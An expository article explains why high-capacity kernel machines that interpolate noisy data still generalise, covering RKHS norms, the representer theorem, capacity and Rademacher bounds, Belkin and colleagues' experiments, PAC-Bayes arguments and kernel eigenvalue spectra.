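# Why high-capacity kernel machines generalise, and what the comparison with neural networks shows

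## What is a kernel machine, and what does inductive bias mean?

A kernel machine is an algorithm that learns from examples and stores them. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the stored examples. The function that scores similarity is called the kernel. The idea dates from the 1960s and became one of the main tools of machine learning in the 1990s, when a kernel method called the support-vector machine rivalled the neural networks of the day at reading handwriting.

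With a common choice of kernel, a kernel machine can fit any labels on its training examples, even meaningless ones. According to older statistical theory, it should then predict badly on new data, yet it often predicts well. Large neural networks behave the same way, but kernel machines are simple enough to analyse with pen and paper, so theorists have since returned to them.

### Learning from examples

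In supervised learning, a learner receives n training examples, each consisting of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label y. The learner must produce a function f that predicts the labels of inputs outside the training set. In classification the label is a category, for instance −1 for a cat and 1 for a dog. In regression it can be any number, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference between prediction and label. The standard assumption is that training examples and later examples are drawn independently from the same fixed, unknown distribution. Training error is the average error of f on the training examples. Test error is its average error on new examples from that distribution, and the goal is to make it low.

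Labels are often partly random. In *Fit without fear*, an overview of the mathematics of deep learning, Belkin (2021) models this label noise by replacing each true label with a coin flip with probability q. With two classes, no classifier can then have a test error below q/2, because the coin flips are unpredictable. A learner interpolates the data if it reproduces every training label exactly, including the random ones. Overfitting means fitting the accidents of the training sample so closely that the test error suffers, and textbooks long treated interpolation as a sure sign of it. Belkin quotes a popular textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

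### Kernels and features

Formally, a kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs that satisfies one condition. Take any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, and add up cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs; the total must never be negative. Two kernels turn up again and again:

Gaussian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Laplace: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and σ is the width, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Both kernels equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. At a distance of one width, the Gaussian kernel is 0.61 and the Laplace kernel is 0.37. Their shapes near zero distance matter more: the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak and the Gaussian kernel a rounded one. A kernel machine's function therefore has corners at the training inputs if it uses Laplace kernels, and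 is smooth everywhere if it uses Gaussian kernels. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) places both in a single family, the Matérn kernels, with the Gaussian as the limit of infinite smoothness. It also lists kernels for text strings, graphs and molecules, since the inputs to a kernel don't have to be points in space.

The kernel matrix is the n by n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Below, K without arguments stands for this matrix.

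The condition on the sums implies that every kernel is an inner product of features. There is always a feature map φ that turns an input x into a vector φ(x), possibly an infinitely long one, such that K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). For example, if the inputs are single numbers, multiplying out the kernel (1 + xx′)² shows that its features are (1, √2x, x²). A linear function of these features is a parabola in x, so a linear method in feature space can fit curves in input space. The kernel gives the inner products directly, so the method never has to compute the features. For the Gaussian kernel, computing them all would be impossible because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

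### The RKHS norm

Each kernel comes with its own collection of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The RKHS contains every weighted sum of kernel functions centred on inputs,

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x),

together with the limits of such sums. It also comes with a measure of how large a function is, the RKHS norm ‖f‖. For the sum above, the squared norm is the total of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. A theorem from the middle of the last century, the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, establishes that each kernel has exactly one RKHS. Choosing a kernel is thus the same act as choosing a set of functions and a ruler to measure them with.

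The ruler registers roughness as well as height. As Kanagawa and colleagues put it, the norm is large when a function takes large values or when it is not smooth. The reason lies in the property that gives the space its name: the value f(x) equals the inner product, within the RKHS, of f and the kernel function centred at x. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then yields

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)).

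If two inputs are nearly identical under the kernel, the square root is close to zero, so only a function with a large norm can take very different values at them.

For the Laplace kernel on a line the norm has an explicit form:

‖f‖² = ½ [ (1/σ) ∫ f(x)² dx + σ ∫ f′(x)² dx ].

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, give the general version for any odd number of dimensions, up to constant factors. One integral measures how far f strays from zero and the other how steep it is, and the width sets the exchange rate between them. Under a wide kernel, steepness accounts for most of the norm. Under a narrow one steepness costs little, and most of the norm comes from staying away from zero over long stretches. (A kernel's eigenvalues give another way to write the same norm, one that also takes the distribution of the data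 into account.)

### Fitting the data, with and without a ridge

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function in the RKHS that minimises

(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)² + λ‖f‖².

The penalty λ‖f‖² is called the ridge. When λ is small, the fitted function follows the labels closely. Increasing λ reduces the function's norm but loosens the fit.

This looks like a search through an infinite-dimensional space. The representer theorem cuts it down to n numbers: the minimiser is always a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, with one coefficient per example. The proof is short. Split any candidate f into two parts, one of them a sum of that kind and the other a remainder orthogonal to every kernel function centred on a training input. The remainder's value at a training input is its inner product with the kernel function there, which is zero. So the remainder changes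 none of the training predictions, yet it adds to the norm, and deleting it always lowers the total. What is left is a linear problem with the solution

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where y is the column of labels and I the identity matrix. To predict at a new x, compute its n kernel values against the training inputs and add them up with the weights α.

As λ shrinks to zero, the weights become α = K⁻¹y, and the solution becomes what Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe as a minimum-norm interpolant. This is the function with the smallest RKHS norm among all those in the RKHS that fit the data exactly. The limit is also called "ridgeless" regression. For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, K is invertible whenever the training inputs all differ, so the formula works for any labels.

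Practitioners often still use a ridge. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on matrix algorithms, lists noisy labels and low-dimensional inputs, where interpolation can overfit seriously, among the reasons. A ridge also helps when a kernel matrix is so close to having no inverse that rounding errors overwhelm the answer. A ridge about the size of the computer's rounding error is then enough to make the answer meaningful.

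Statisticians derive the same formula by treating the unknown function as a random draw from a Gaussian process. Its values at any finite set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances given by K. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the average of all such functions, conditional on the data, is the minimum-norm interpolant.

### Why gradient descent finds the same function

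Deep networks have no formula like K⁻¹y. Engineers train them by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that lower the training error. A kernel machine can be trained the same way. Its function is f(x) = w·φ(x), where w is a vector of weights, and here training starts from w = 0 without the ridge. The gradient of the squared error on example i is 2(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)φ(xᵢ), a multiple of that example's feature vector. Every step therefore adds a combination of the vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) to w, so f is always a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. Only one function of that form fits all the labels, the minimum-norm interpolant, and gradient descent converges to it if the steps are small enough.

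The norm appears nowhere in the objective here. The small norm comes from the starting point together with the shape of the updates.

Without a ridge penalty, the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on its initial weights. According to a derivation in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), it is the ridgeless solution plus a term determined by those weights. This term is zero at every training input, so it doesn't affect the training error, but it changes the predictions elsewhere. With a positive ridge penalty, the influence of the initial weights decays, and gradient descent converges to the ridge solution from any starting point.

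Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, point out that every strictly convex loss, or measure of error, leads to the same interpolant, and so does stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples at each step. They infer that the choice of loss is unlikely to explain how well an interpolating kernel machine predicts.

### Two points and two kernels

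A tiny example shows how much is left for the kernel to decide. Let the training set be x = 0 with label 1 and x = 1 with label −1, and use the Laplace kernel of width σ. The kernel matrix has ones on its diagonal and r = exp(−1/σ) in the other two places. The weights must satisfy

α₁ + rα₂ = 1 and rα₁ + α₂ = −1,

so α₁ = 1/(1 − r) and α₂ = −α₁. The minimum-norm interpolant is

f(x) = [exp(−|x|/σ) − exp(−|x − 1|/σ)] / (1 − r).

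With σ = 1, r is 0.3679, and at x = 0.25 the formula gives (0.7788 − 0.4724)/0.6321, about 0.485. With σ = 0.1, r is practically zero, and the prediction at the same point is 0.0821 − 0.0006, about 0.082. Both functions fit the two training points exactly, and the data and algorithm are the same, so the roughly sixfold difference must come from the kernel.

The explicit norm from above makes the choice visible, because it allows each function to be measured with the other kernel's ruler.

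| Interpolant | f(0) | f(0.25) | f(1) | Squared norm, width 1 | Squared norm, width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, width 1 | 1 | 0.485 | −1 | 3.16 | 6.86 |
| Laplace, width 0.1 | 1 | 0.082 | −1 | 10.1 | 2.00 |

The wide kernel's function is nearly a straight line between the two points. The narrow kernel's function spikes up at 0 and down at 1, and is almost zero in between. Under the wide kernel's norm, the spiky function has three times the squared norm of the nearly straight one because its spikes are steep. Under the narrow kernel's norm, the nearly straight function has the larger squared norm.

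Which function is better depends on the true function. If that is the straight line 1 − 2x, the correct value at 0.25 is 0.5, and the wide kernel comes very close to it. If the true function is zero everywhere and the two labels are noise, the narrow kernel is far more accurate between the points, because fitting the noise affects its predictions only near them.

### Capacity

A learner's capacity is a measure of how many different labellings of the data it can fit. With two classes, n inputs have 2ⁿ possible labellings. The best-known single-number measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is three. The number of parameters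 is a poor substitute for the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

A Gaussian or Laplace kernel machine can fit any labels y on any n distinct inputs, because its kernel matrix K is invertible and the weights K⁻¹y reproduce the labels exactly. For example, it can fit all 1,048,576 ways of labelling twenty inputs with two classes. Its capacity has no upper limit, so an inability to fit meaningless labels cannot explain why it generalises.

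### Regularisation and inductive bias

Something other than limited capacity must keep a high-capacity kernel machine from overfitting. Writers on machine learning often used "regularisation" and "inductive bias" interchangeably for this, but Belkin and colleagues proposed separating the terms. In their usage, regularisation changes the learner's predictions on the training data, while inductive bias is a preference for certain functions that leaves those predictions unchanged. Inductive bias therefore determines which function the learner chooses among those that fit the training data exactly.

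The two-point example illustrates both regularisation and inductive bias. Adding a ridge of λ = 0.1 to the kernel of width 1 is regularisation. It lowers the prediction at x = 0 from 1 to 0.863, so the machine no longer fits its training label exactly. Changing the width from 1 to 0.1 without a ridge changes the inductive bias. The predictions at 0 and 1 stay the same, but the one at 0.25 falls from 0.485 to 0.082. Stopping gradient descent before it has fitted the labels is also regularisation, because for kernel methods it is effectively equivalent to adding a ridge.

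Once a learner interpolates its training data, how well it generalises depends almost entirely on its inductive bias. Belkin and colleagues note that the interpolating functions in the RKHS are dense in the space of square-integrable functions. This means that for any square-integrable function, however absurd, some member of the RKHS fits all the training labels exactly and is, on average, as close to that function as you like. You therefore cannot infer test error from a perfect fit alone, because it depends on which perfect fit the learner returns.

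The 2018 distinction does not match the older textbook one between restriction bias, which excludes some functions altogether, and preference bias, which ranks the functions it allows. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the newer terms and observe that regularisation and inductive bias, in this sense, are both preference biases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses "soft inductive biases" for much the same idea and argues that a learner can generalise well without restricting its functions at all.

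Researchers who agree on these definitions still dispute what they explain. Belkin summarises the kernel machine's rule as selecting the smoothest function among those that fit the data perfectly. He regards this as a very pure form of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that nobody has justified this appeal to simplicity. Classical theorems connect the low capacity of a whole class of functions with a small gap between training and test error, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none that connects the simplicity of a single function with good prediction. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe functions.

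The two-point example supports their point about language. Each kernel width selects the exact fit that is smoothest by its own norm, but the two fits differ by a factor of six at x = 0.25. "Smoothest" is therefore meaningful only once the kernel is fixed, which leaves the question of whether that kernel suits the task.

### Why compare kernels with neural networks?

Kernel machines are useful for understanding neural networks because they can be solved exactly. Deep networks have no comparable solution, and Belkin and colleagues observed in 2018 that they also have no analogue of the representer theorem and that it is unclear how best to define a norm for them. A two-layer network computes features of its input with one layer of weights and adds them up with a second. If the first layer is frozen at its starting values and only the second is trained, the network is a linear function of fixed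 features, which makes it a kernel machine with K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Bartlett and colleagues note that very wide networks with random starting weights stay close to the solution for a kernel called the neural tangent kernel throughout training, even when all their layers are trained. If a kernel machine shows the same surprising behaviour as a neural network, learned features are not needed to explain it. They are an obvious possible explanation when a network does better than its own kernel.

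## If a kernel machine can fit anything, why do capacity bounds not explain its success?

In the 1990s, kernel machines were a prominent application of the classical theorems that tie low capacity to a small gap between training and test error, because designers could easily control capacity through the RKHS norm. These theorems no longer guarantee anything when a kernel machine fits noisy labels exactly.

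### Universal kernels and the classical advice

Gaussian and Laplace kernels can fit any labels on a finite set of points, and they are also universal. This means that for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region of input space, and any tolerance ε, the kernel's RKHS contains a function that stays within ε of g at every point of the region. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that such fixed-feature models can be more flexible than any neural network that fits in a computer's memory.

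Universality is a property of the whole RKHS, with no limit on the norm. Suppose the label jumps from −1 to 1 at some boundary. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS is smooth, so none can match the jump exactly, and the norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. If the norm must stay below some number B, the kernel machine is no longer universal and its capacity is limited.

Vladimir Vapnik's theory, as Belkin summarises it, requires training error to be a good guide to test error for every function in the class at once, and the learner to control the capacity of the class. A larger class allows a lower training error but also a wider gap between training and test error. Under this theory, the designer should therefore enlarge the class only until the two effects balance.

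Kernel machines usually limited the norm in one of two ways. The support-vector machine finds the function of smallest norm with yf(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. In feature space the boundary f(x) = 0 is a flat surface, and every training example lies at least 1/‖f‖ from it. This distance is the margin, so a smaller norm means a wider margin. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty, λ‖f‖², to the total squared error and minimises the sum. With labels of ±1, the sum is n for the zero function, so it is at most n for the ridge solution. Therefore λ‖f‖² ≤ n, and the norm is at most √(n/λ).

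### How a norm-based bound works

A limit on the norm yields a guarantee because it limits how well functions can match pure noise. A coin toss gives each training input xᵢ a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1. For each round of tosses, we find the largest average of sᵢf(xᵢ) that any function f of norm at most B achieves. The average of this maximum over many rounds is the Rademacher complexity of the class.

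For a kernel machine, f(x) = w·φ(x), so the best w of length at most B points along the sum of the vectors sᵢφ(xᵢ), and its agreement with the random signs sᵢ is B/n times the length of that sum. The squared length is the total of sᵢsⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero, and the others add up to n if K(x, x) = 1, as it does for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The average length is therefore at most √n, and the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√n.

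A standard theorem then gives, with high probability and for every function in the class at once,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B/√n + a small term that shrinks with n.

The theorem needs a loss that never changes by more than the prediction does. A suitable loss for classification equals 1 when yf(x) is negative, falls linearly to 0 as yf(x) rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never smaller than the classification error, so a bound on it also bounds that error. With B = 10, the middle term is 0.2 for 10,000 examples and 0.02 for a million. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so an infinite-dimensional feature space does not loosen it.

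Belkin and colleagues give the general shape of most published bounds for kernel methods:

|training loss − expected loss| ≤ C₁ + C₂‖f‖^α / n^β,

where none of the constants is negative. Such a bound is useful only if the norm of the learned function grows slowly enough for n^β to keep up with it.

### The random-label experiment

The 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, made the problem famous for neural networks. They replaced the training labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, popular networks still reached almost zero training error, although there was nothing to learn and their test error was high. The same networks had low training and test error when trained on the true labels.

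The random-label result all but ruled out the earlier hope that training only reaches a small, simple part of the functions a network can express, since a small class could not have fitted random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation (data augmentation, weight decay and dropout), and test accuracy on the real labels fell only slightly.

*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, as are naive uses of Rademacher complexity. Belkin identifies a gap in the original argument: if the true labels contain almost no noise, a data-dependent bound, such as a margin bound, might still give a useful guarantee for a function with zero training error. Closing this gap requires data with a known amount of noise.

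### Kernel machines on clean and noisy data

Belkin and colleagues supplied such data in 2018, using kernel machines instead of deep networks. They began with six unmodified real datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), two collections of speech (TIMIT and HINT-S) and newsgroup posts. They trained each machine iteratively, recording the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data, and also computed the exact interpolant K⁻¹y directly. They used subsamples of some of the larger datasets.

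The table shows test classification error in per cent. "Best pass" is the lowest of the five recorded errors, which overstates the benefit of early stopping because a practitioner could not use the test set to choose when to stop.

| Dataset | Gaussian, best pass | Gaussian, interpolant | Laplace, best pass | Laplace, interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
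| SVHN | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
| HINT-S | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the interpolant is at most 0.6 points worse than the best pass. The largest shortfall, 2.6 points, is for the Gaussian kernel on newsgroup posts. Fitting the training data exactly does not explain the high error on CIFAR-10, which is about 50% (guessing gives 90%).

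Next came the noise. Belkin and colleagues replaced a fraction ε of the labels with random ones, in the training and test sets alike. With k classes, a classifier whose error on the original labels is P then has an error of

ε(k − 1)/k + (1 − ε)P.

The Bayes rate, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve, obeys the same formula.

In their two synthetic datasets, the best classifier is known exactly. Each input has 50 coordinates, only one of which carries information about the label. In one dataset, the two classes lie ten standard deviations apart on that coordinate, so a nearly perfect classifier exists. Adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the fitted function more than tenfold, but the test error stayed close to optimal. In the other dataset, the classes are only two standard deviations apart, and the Bayes rate is 15.9% before any noise is added. The test error of the interpolating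 machines stayed within five percentage points of the optimum, with or without added noise.

On MNIST, with 15,000 training digits and clean labels, the Laplace interpolant had a test error of 2.39% and the Gaussian 2.07%. With 10% label noise, the errors were 11.41% and 12.16%. By the formula above, they would have been 11.15% and 10.86% if the noise in the training data had had no effect on the classifiers. Fitting roughly 1,350 wrong labels exactly therefore raised the Laplace machine's error by about 0.3 points and the Gaussian machine's by about 1.3. The nearest-neighbour rule, which also interpolates because it copies the label of the closest training example, had an error of 21.21%.

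Even with 80% of the labels randomised, the kernel machines did much better than chance. On MNIST at that noise level, the Bayes error is about 72%, compared with 90% for guessing. On the overlapping synthetic classes, the corresponding errors are 43% and 50%.

Belkin and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment and counted the epochs (passes through the data) that each kernel needed to reach zero training error.

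| | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, original labels | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplace, random labels | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, original labels | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random labels | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

The Laplace kernel fits random labels almost as easily as real ones, much like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, which needed about three times as many training passes for random labels. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel needed more than forty times as many passes for random labels as for real ones. The two kernels still had similar test errors on real data, though this similarity does not hold in low dimensions. If difficulty in fitting noise explained good predictions, the Gaussian kernel should have predicted much better. Belkin and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends on the structure of the kernel, not on how easily the training procedure can fit the labels.

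### Why the norm grows

The experiments show that test error can stay low while the norm shoots up. Belkin and colleagues also proved that, with noisy labels and a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian, the norm has to shoot up. Their theorem concerns labels of ±1 and inputs in a bounded region of d-dimensional space. It assumes that, over some part of the region, the input does not fully determine the label. A function overfits with margin t if it classifies every training example correctly and yf(x) exceeds t for at least a fixed share of them. The margin is needed because otherwise you could multiply an interpolating function by a tiny number and get a perfect classifier with a tiny norm. The theorem states that, with high probability, every function that overfits with margin t has

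‖f‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that don't depend on n. The proof is easiest to follow if every training example clears the margin.

1. Measure the misfit by the hinge loss, which is t − yf(x) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The overfitted function has a training loss of zero.
2. Label noise puts a floor under the expected loss. If the less likely label occurs at x with probability p, no prediction at x has an expected hinge loss below 2tp. Averaged over inputs, the floor is 2t times the Bayes rate. The gap between training and expected loss is at least this large.
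3. A classical theorem limits the gap for all functions of norm at most R. It is at most C₁γ + C₂√(V/n), where V is the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points that these functions can label in every possible way with a buffer of at least γ.
4. Choose γ small enough that C₁γ is half the floor. If the overfitted function has norm at most R, the other term must make up the rest, so V must be at least a constant times n.
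5. For the Gaussian kernel, V grows no faster than the d-th power of log(R/γ). Hence log(R/γ) must be at least a constant times n^(1/d), and taking exponentials gives the theorem.

Substituting this norm into the general bound makes the numerator grow faster than any power of n. The right-hand side therefore goes to infinity as data accumulate, and the bound eventually guarantees nothing. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm and might avoid this problem, but Belkin and colleagues note that these contain a non-zero accuracy parameter and so do not cover exact interpolation.

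The theorem is weak for high-dimensional data because its exponent contains the d-th root of n. In two dimensions, going from 10,000 examples to a million raises n^(1/d) from 100 to 1,000. In 50 dimensions, the same increase raises it from 1.20 to 1.32, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it is barely above 1 for any realistic dataset size. The evidence that norms become large on such data comes from the measurements. The theorem also does not cover the Laplace kernel, which is not smooth, or data without label noise.

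A cruder calculation covers every kernel with K(x, x) = 1, including the Laplace kernel, in any dimension. The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is the sum of yᵢyⱼ(K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ over all pairs, and every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is at least 1. If a fraction q of the labels are coin flips, each label has variance q(2 − q) around its mean, so the squared norm is at least q(2 − q)n on average. Setting B to this norm makes the term 2B/√n about 2√(q(2 − q)) or more, which does not depend on n. At q = 0.032 this is already 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, so more data cannot make the bound useful.

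Belkin's further objection applies to any bound on the gap between training and test error, whatever its measure of capacity. A function that interpolates labels with noise level q has a training error of 0 and a test error of at least q/2. A correct bound must therefore exceed q/2, and a useful one must stay below 1/2. At q = 0.8 the bound must fall between 0.4 and 0.5, a factor of only 1.25, and general bounds come with constants and logarithms much larger than that. The capacity term would also have to change with the noise level, and it is hard to see how an ordinary measure of capacity could.

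### Bounds that apply only to interpolating functions

Part of the answer is that the norm of the interpolating solution depends on the noise level. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a linear regression problem designed to show this. The label depends on a few "signal" coordinates plus noise of variance σ², and the input also has very many "junk" coordinates, each with a tiny variance. The minimum-norm interpolator then gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the signal coordinates alone, because the junk coordinates absorb the noise. As n grows, the test error falls to σ², the best possible value.

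Zhou and colleagues proved that ordinary bounds cannot account for this success. Among all functions with a norm no larger than the interpolant's, the worst gap between training and test error goes to infinity. Narrowing the class to the functions that the algorithm typically returns doesn't help if the bound limits the gap in both directions. Flipping the signs of all the junk coordinates in the training data gives an equally likely training set. A function fitted to the flipped data has a test error near σ², but it predicts the noise in the original training set with the wrong sign, so its error there is about 4σ². The gap is therefore about 3σ², but the proof needs a gap of σ².

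That function predicts well, and the only problem with it is its high training error. Zhou and colleagues therefore restricted the bound to functions that have both low norm and zero training error. They showed that this restriction is enough to explain the result in their setting, though neither condition is enough by itself.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. Write T for the average squared length of an input. Every interpolating function with norm at most B has a test error of at most about B²T/n. The true function has some norm b, and fitting the noise raises the norm of the interpolant to about b + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives

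(σ + b√(T/n))²,

which approaches σ² when T/n goes to zero. The norm still grows without limit, but at exactly the rate that the bound turns back into the noise level. Belkin's objection about constants does not apply, because here the leading constant is 1.

The result holds for every interpolating function of nearly minimal norm, so it identifies low norm as the cause, rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution. But the proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, which kernel features are not, and that their variance is spread thinly over many more than n directions. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a tight bound should fail for other data, but leave the question open. Their conditions fail for a Gaussian kernel on inputs of fixed dimension, which is the setting of Belkin and colleagues' theorem.

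### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Andrew Gordon Wilson rejects the premise that generalisation ever needed rethinking. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he argues that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalise everything a learner could fit. Other bounds, just as old, penalise only the function it chose. The simplest of them starts with a prior, a list of weights P(h) that add up to at most 1 and that you fix before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in the list has

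test error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n).

The proof allows the bound for each function h to fail with probability P(h)δ. These probabilities sum to at most δ, however many functions there are. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that if all the weights P(h) are equal, the formula reduces to the textbook bound for a finite class. Any improvement therefore comes from unequal weights. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single functions to distributions over functions.

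Such a bound can distinguish real labels from random ones. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, a function with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that fits them all has a guaranteed test error of about 8%. A function that fits 50,000 random labels must, on average, have a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less, whatever the prior, so its bound is above 100%. One choice of prior gives more weight to functions that a computer can store in a smaller file. Wilson reports that researchers have used priors of this kind to guarantee an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

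One of Wilson's examples is a kernel method, a Gaussian process that fits CIFAR-10 with no training error even as more of the labels are altered. Its test error rises steadily, as it does for the networks of Zhang and colleagues, and its marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels, falls. The marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so the bound loosens as test error rises. His other example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise.

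The argument removes the apparent paradox by showing that a learner able to fit anything can still have a guarantee when the data are orderly. It explains much less about good predictions from very noisy labels. With two classes and 10% of the labels wrong, the noise carries 0.325 nats of information per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so log 1/P(h) must be at least about 0.325n for any function that reproduces the labels. The bound above then cannot go below 40%, however large n becomes. A sharper version for functions with zero training error gets down to 28%. The best possible error is 10%, and the kernel machines of Belkin and colleagues came far closer to it than either bound does.

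The bound is a theorem about individual functions, which is close to what Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing from appeals to simplicity. But it holds for any prior, including one that favours convoluted functions, so simplicity helps only if simple functions fit the data. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by showing that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the prior spreads its weight across levels of training error. To guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with one common bound, the prior must put a weight of more than 5 × 10⁻¹² on functions with less than 1.65% training error. Even this small weight is demanding, because random guessing on MNIST would achieve such an error with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

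Many of the impressive bounds for neural networks use a prior trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues examined fourteen such results and found that in thirteen, testing on the held-out data alone would have given a better guarantee. In their view, these bounds show that a network generalises but don't explain why. They give more credit to priors based on file size, which use no data, but attribute the success of those priors to the idea of compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory. For a kernel machine, the prior is the Gaussian process with the kernel as its covariance function, and it puts enough weight on good predictors only if the kernel suits the task.

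## How does the kernel choose among the functions that fit?

A kernel machine without a ridge returns the exact fit with the smallest RKHS norm, so you need to know which functions have a small norm to predict what it returns. To find out, theorists break functions down into basic patterns, as a sound can be broken down into pure tones. The kernel and the input distribution determine these patterns and an eigenvalue for each. From the eigenvalues and the target function, you can estimate how well the machine will predict from a given number of examples, without training it.

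### Modes and eigenvalues

Take a function φ, multiply it by K(x, x′), and average over inputs x′ drawn from the data distribution. The result is a function of x, usually a different one. For certain special functions it is the original function times a number:

average over x′ of K(x, x′)φ(x′) = λφ(x).

Such a φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and λ is its eigenvalue. The two together make up a mode, and the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, is the kernel's spectrum. (Since λ now stands for eigenvalues, the ridge is δ from here on.)

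By convention, the square of each eigenfunction averages 1 over the data, and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages 0. A target function f is then a sum v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, and vᵢ² is the power that f has in mode i. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) describe the modes as the directions in the kernel's feature space along which the mapped inputs spread out most. Each eigenvalue is the amount of spread along one direction, and its eigenfunction is an input's position along that direction, rescaled.

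In these terms the squared RKHS norm is

‖f‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

One unit of power in a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 adds about 1.1 to the squared norm, and one unit in a mode with eigenvalue 1/90 adds 90. If either mode fits the labels equally well, the minimum-norm interpolant consists almost entirely of the first mode.

The width σ of the Laplace kernel controls how quickly its eigenvalues fall with frequency. On a line, the kernel's norm for a wave of frequency ω is (1 + σ²ω²)/2σ per unit of power, so when inputs are spread evenly over a long stretch of the line, the wave's eigenvalue is proportional to σ/(1 + σ²ω²). At width 1, a wave with ω = 10 has an eigenvalue 101 times smaller than that of a nearly constant function. At width 0.1 it is only 2 times smaller, which is why the narrow kernel in the two-point example returned spikes.

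A kernel's eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the kernel. Symmetry makes them easy to find in some cases. A rotation-invariant kernel keeps the same value when both inputs are rotated together, so it depends only on their lengths and inner product. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are rotation-invariant, as are the kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected networks. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of every such kernel are a constant and the sines and cosines of each whole-number frequency. On a sphere they are the spherical harmonics, which generalise sines and cosines to higher dimensions. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way also preserves lengths and inner products, so a rotation-invariant kernel carries no information about which pixels are neighbours.

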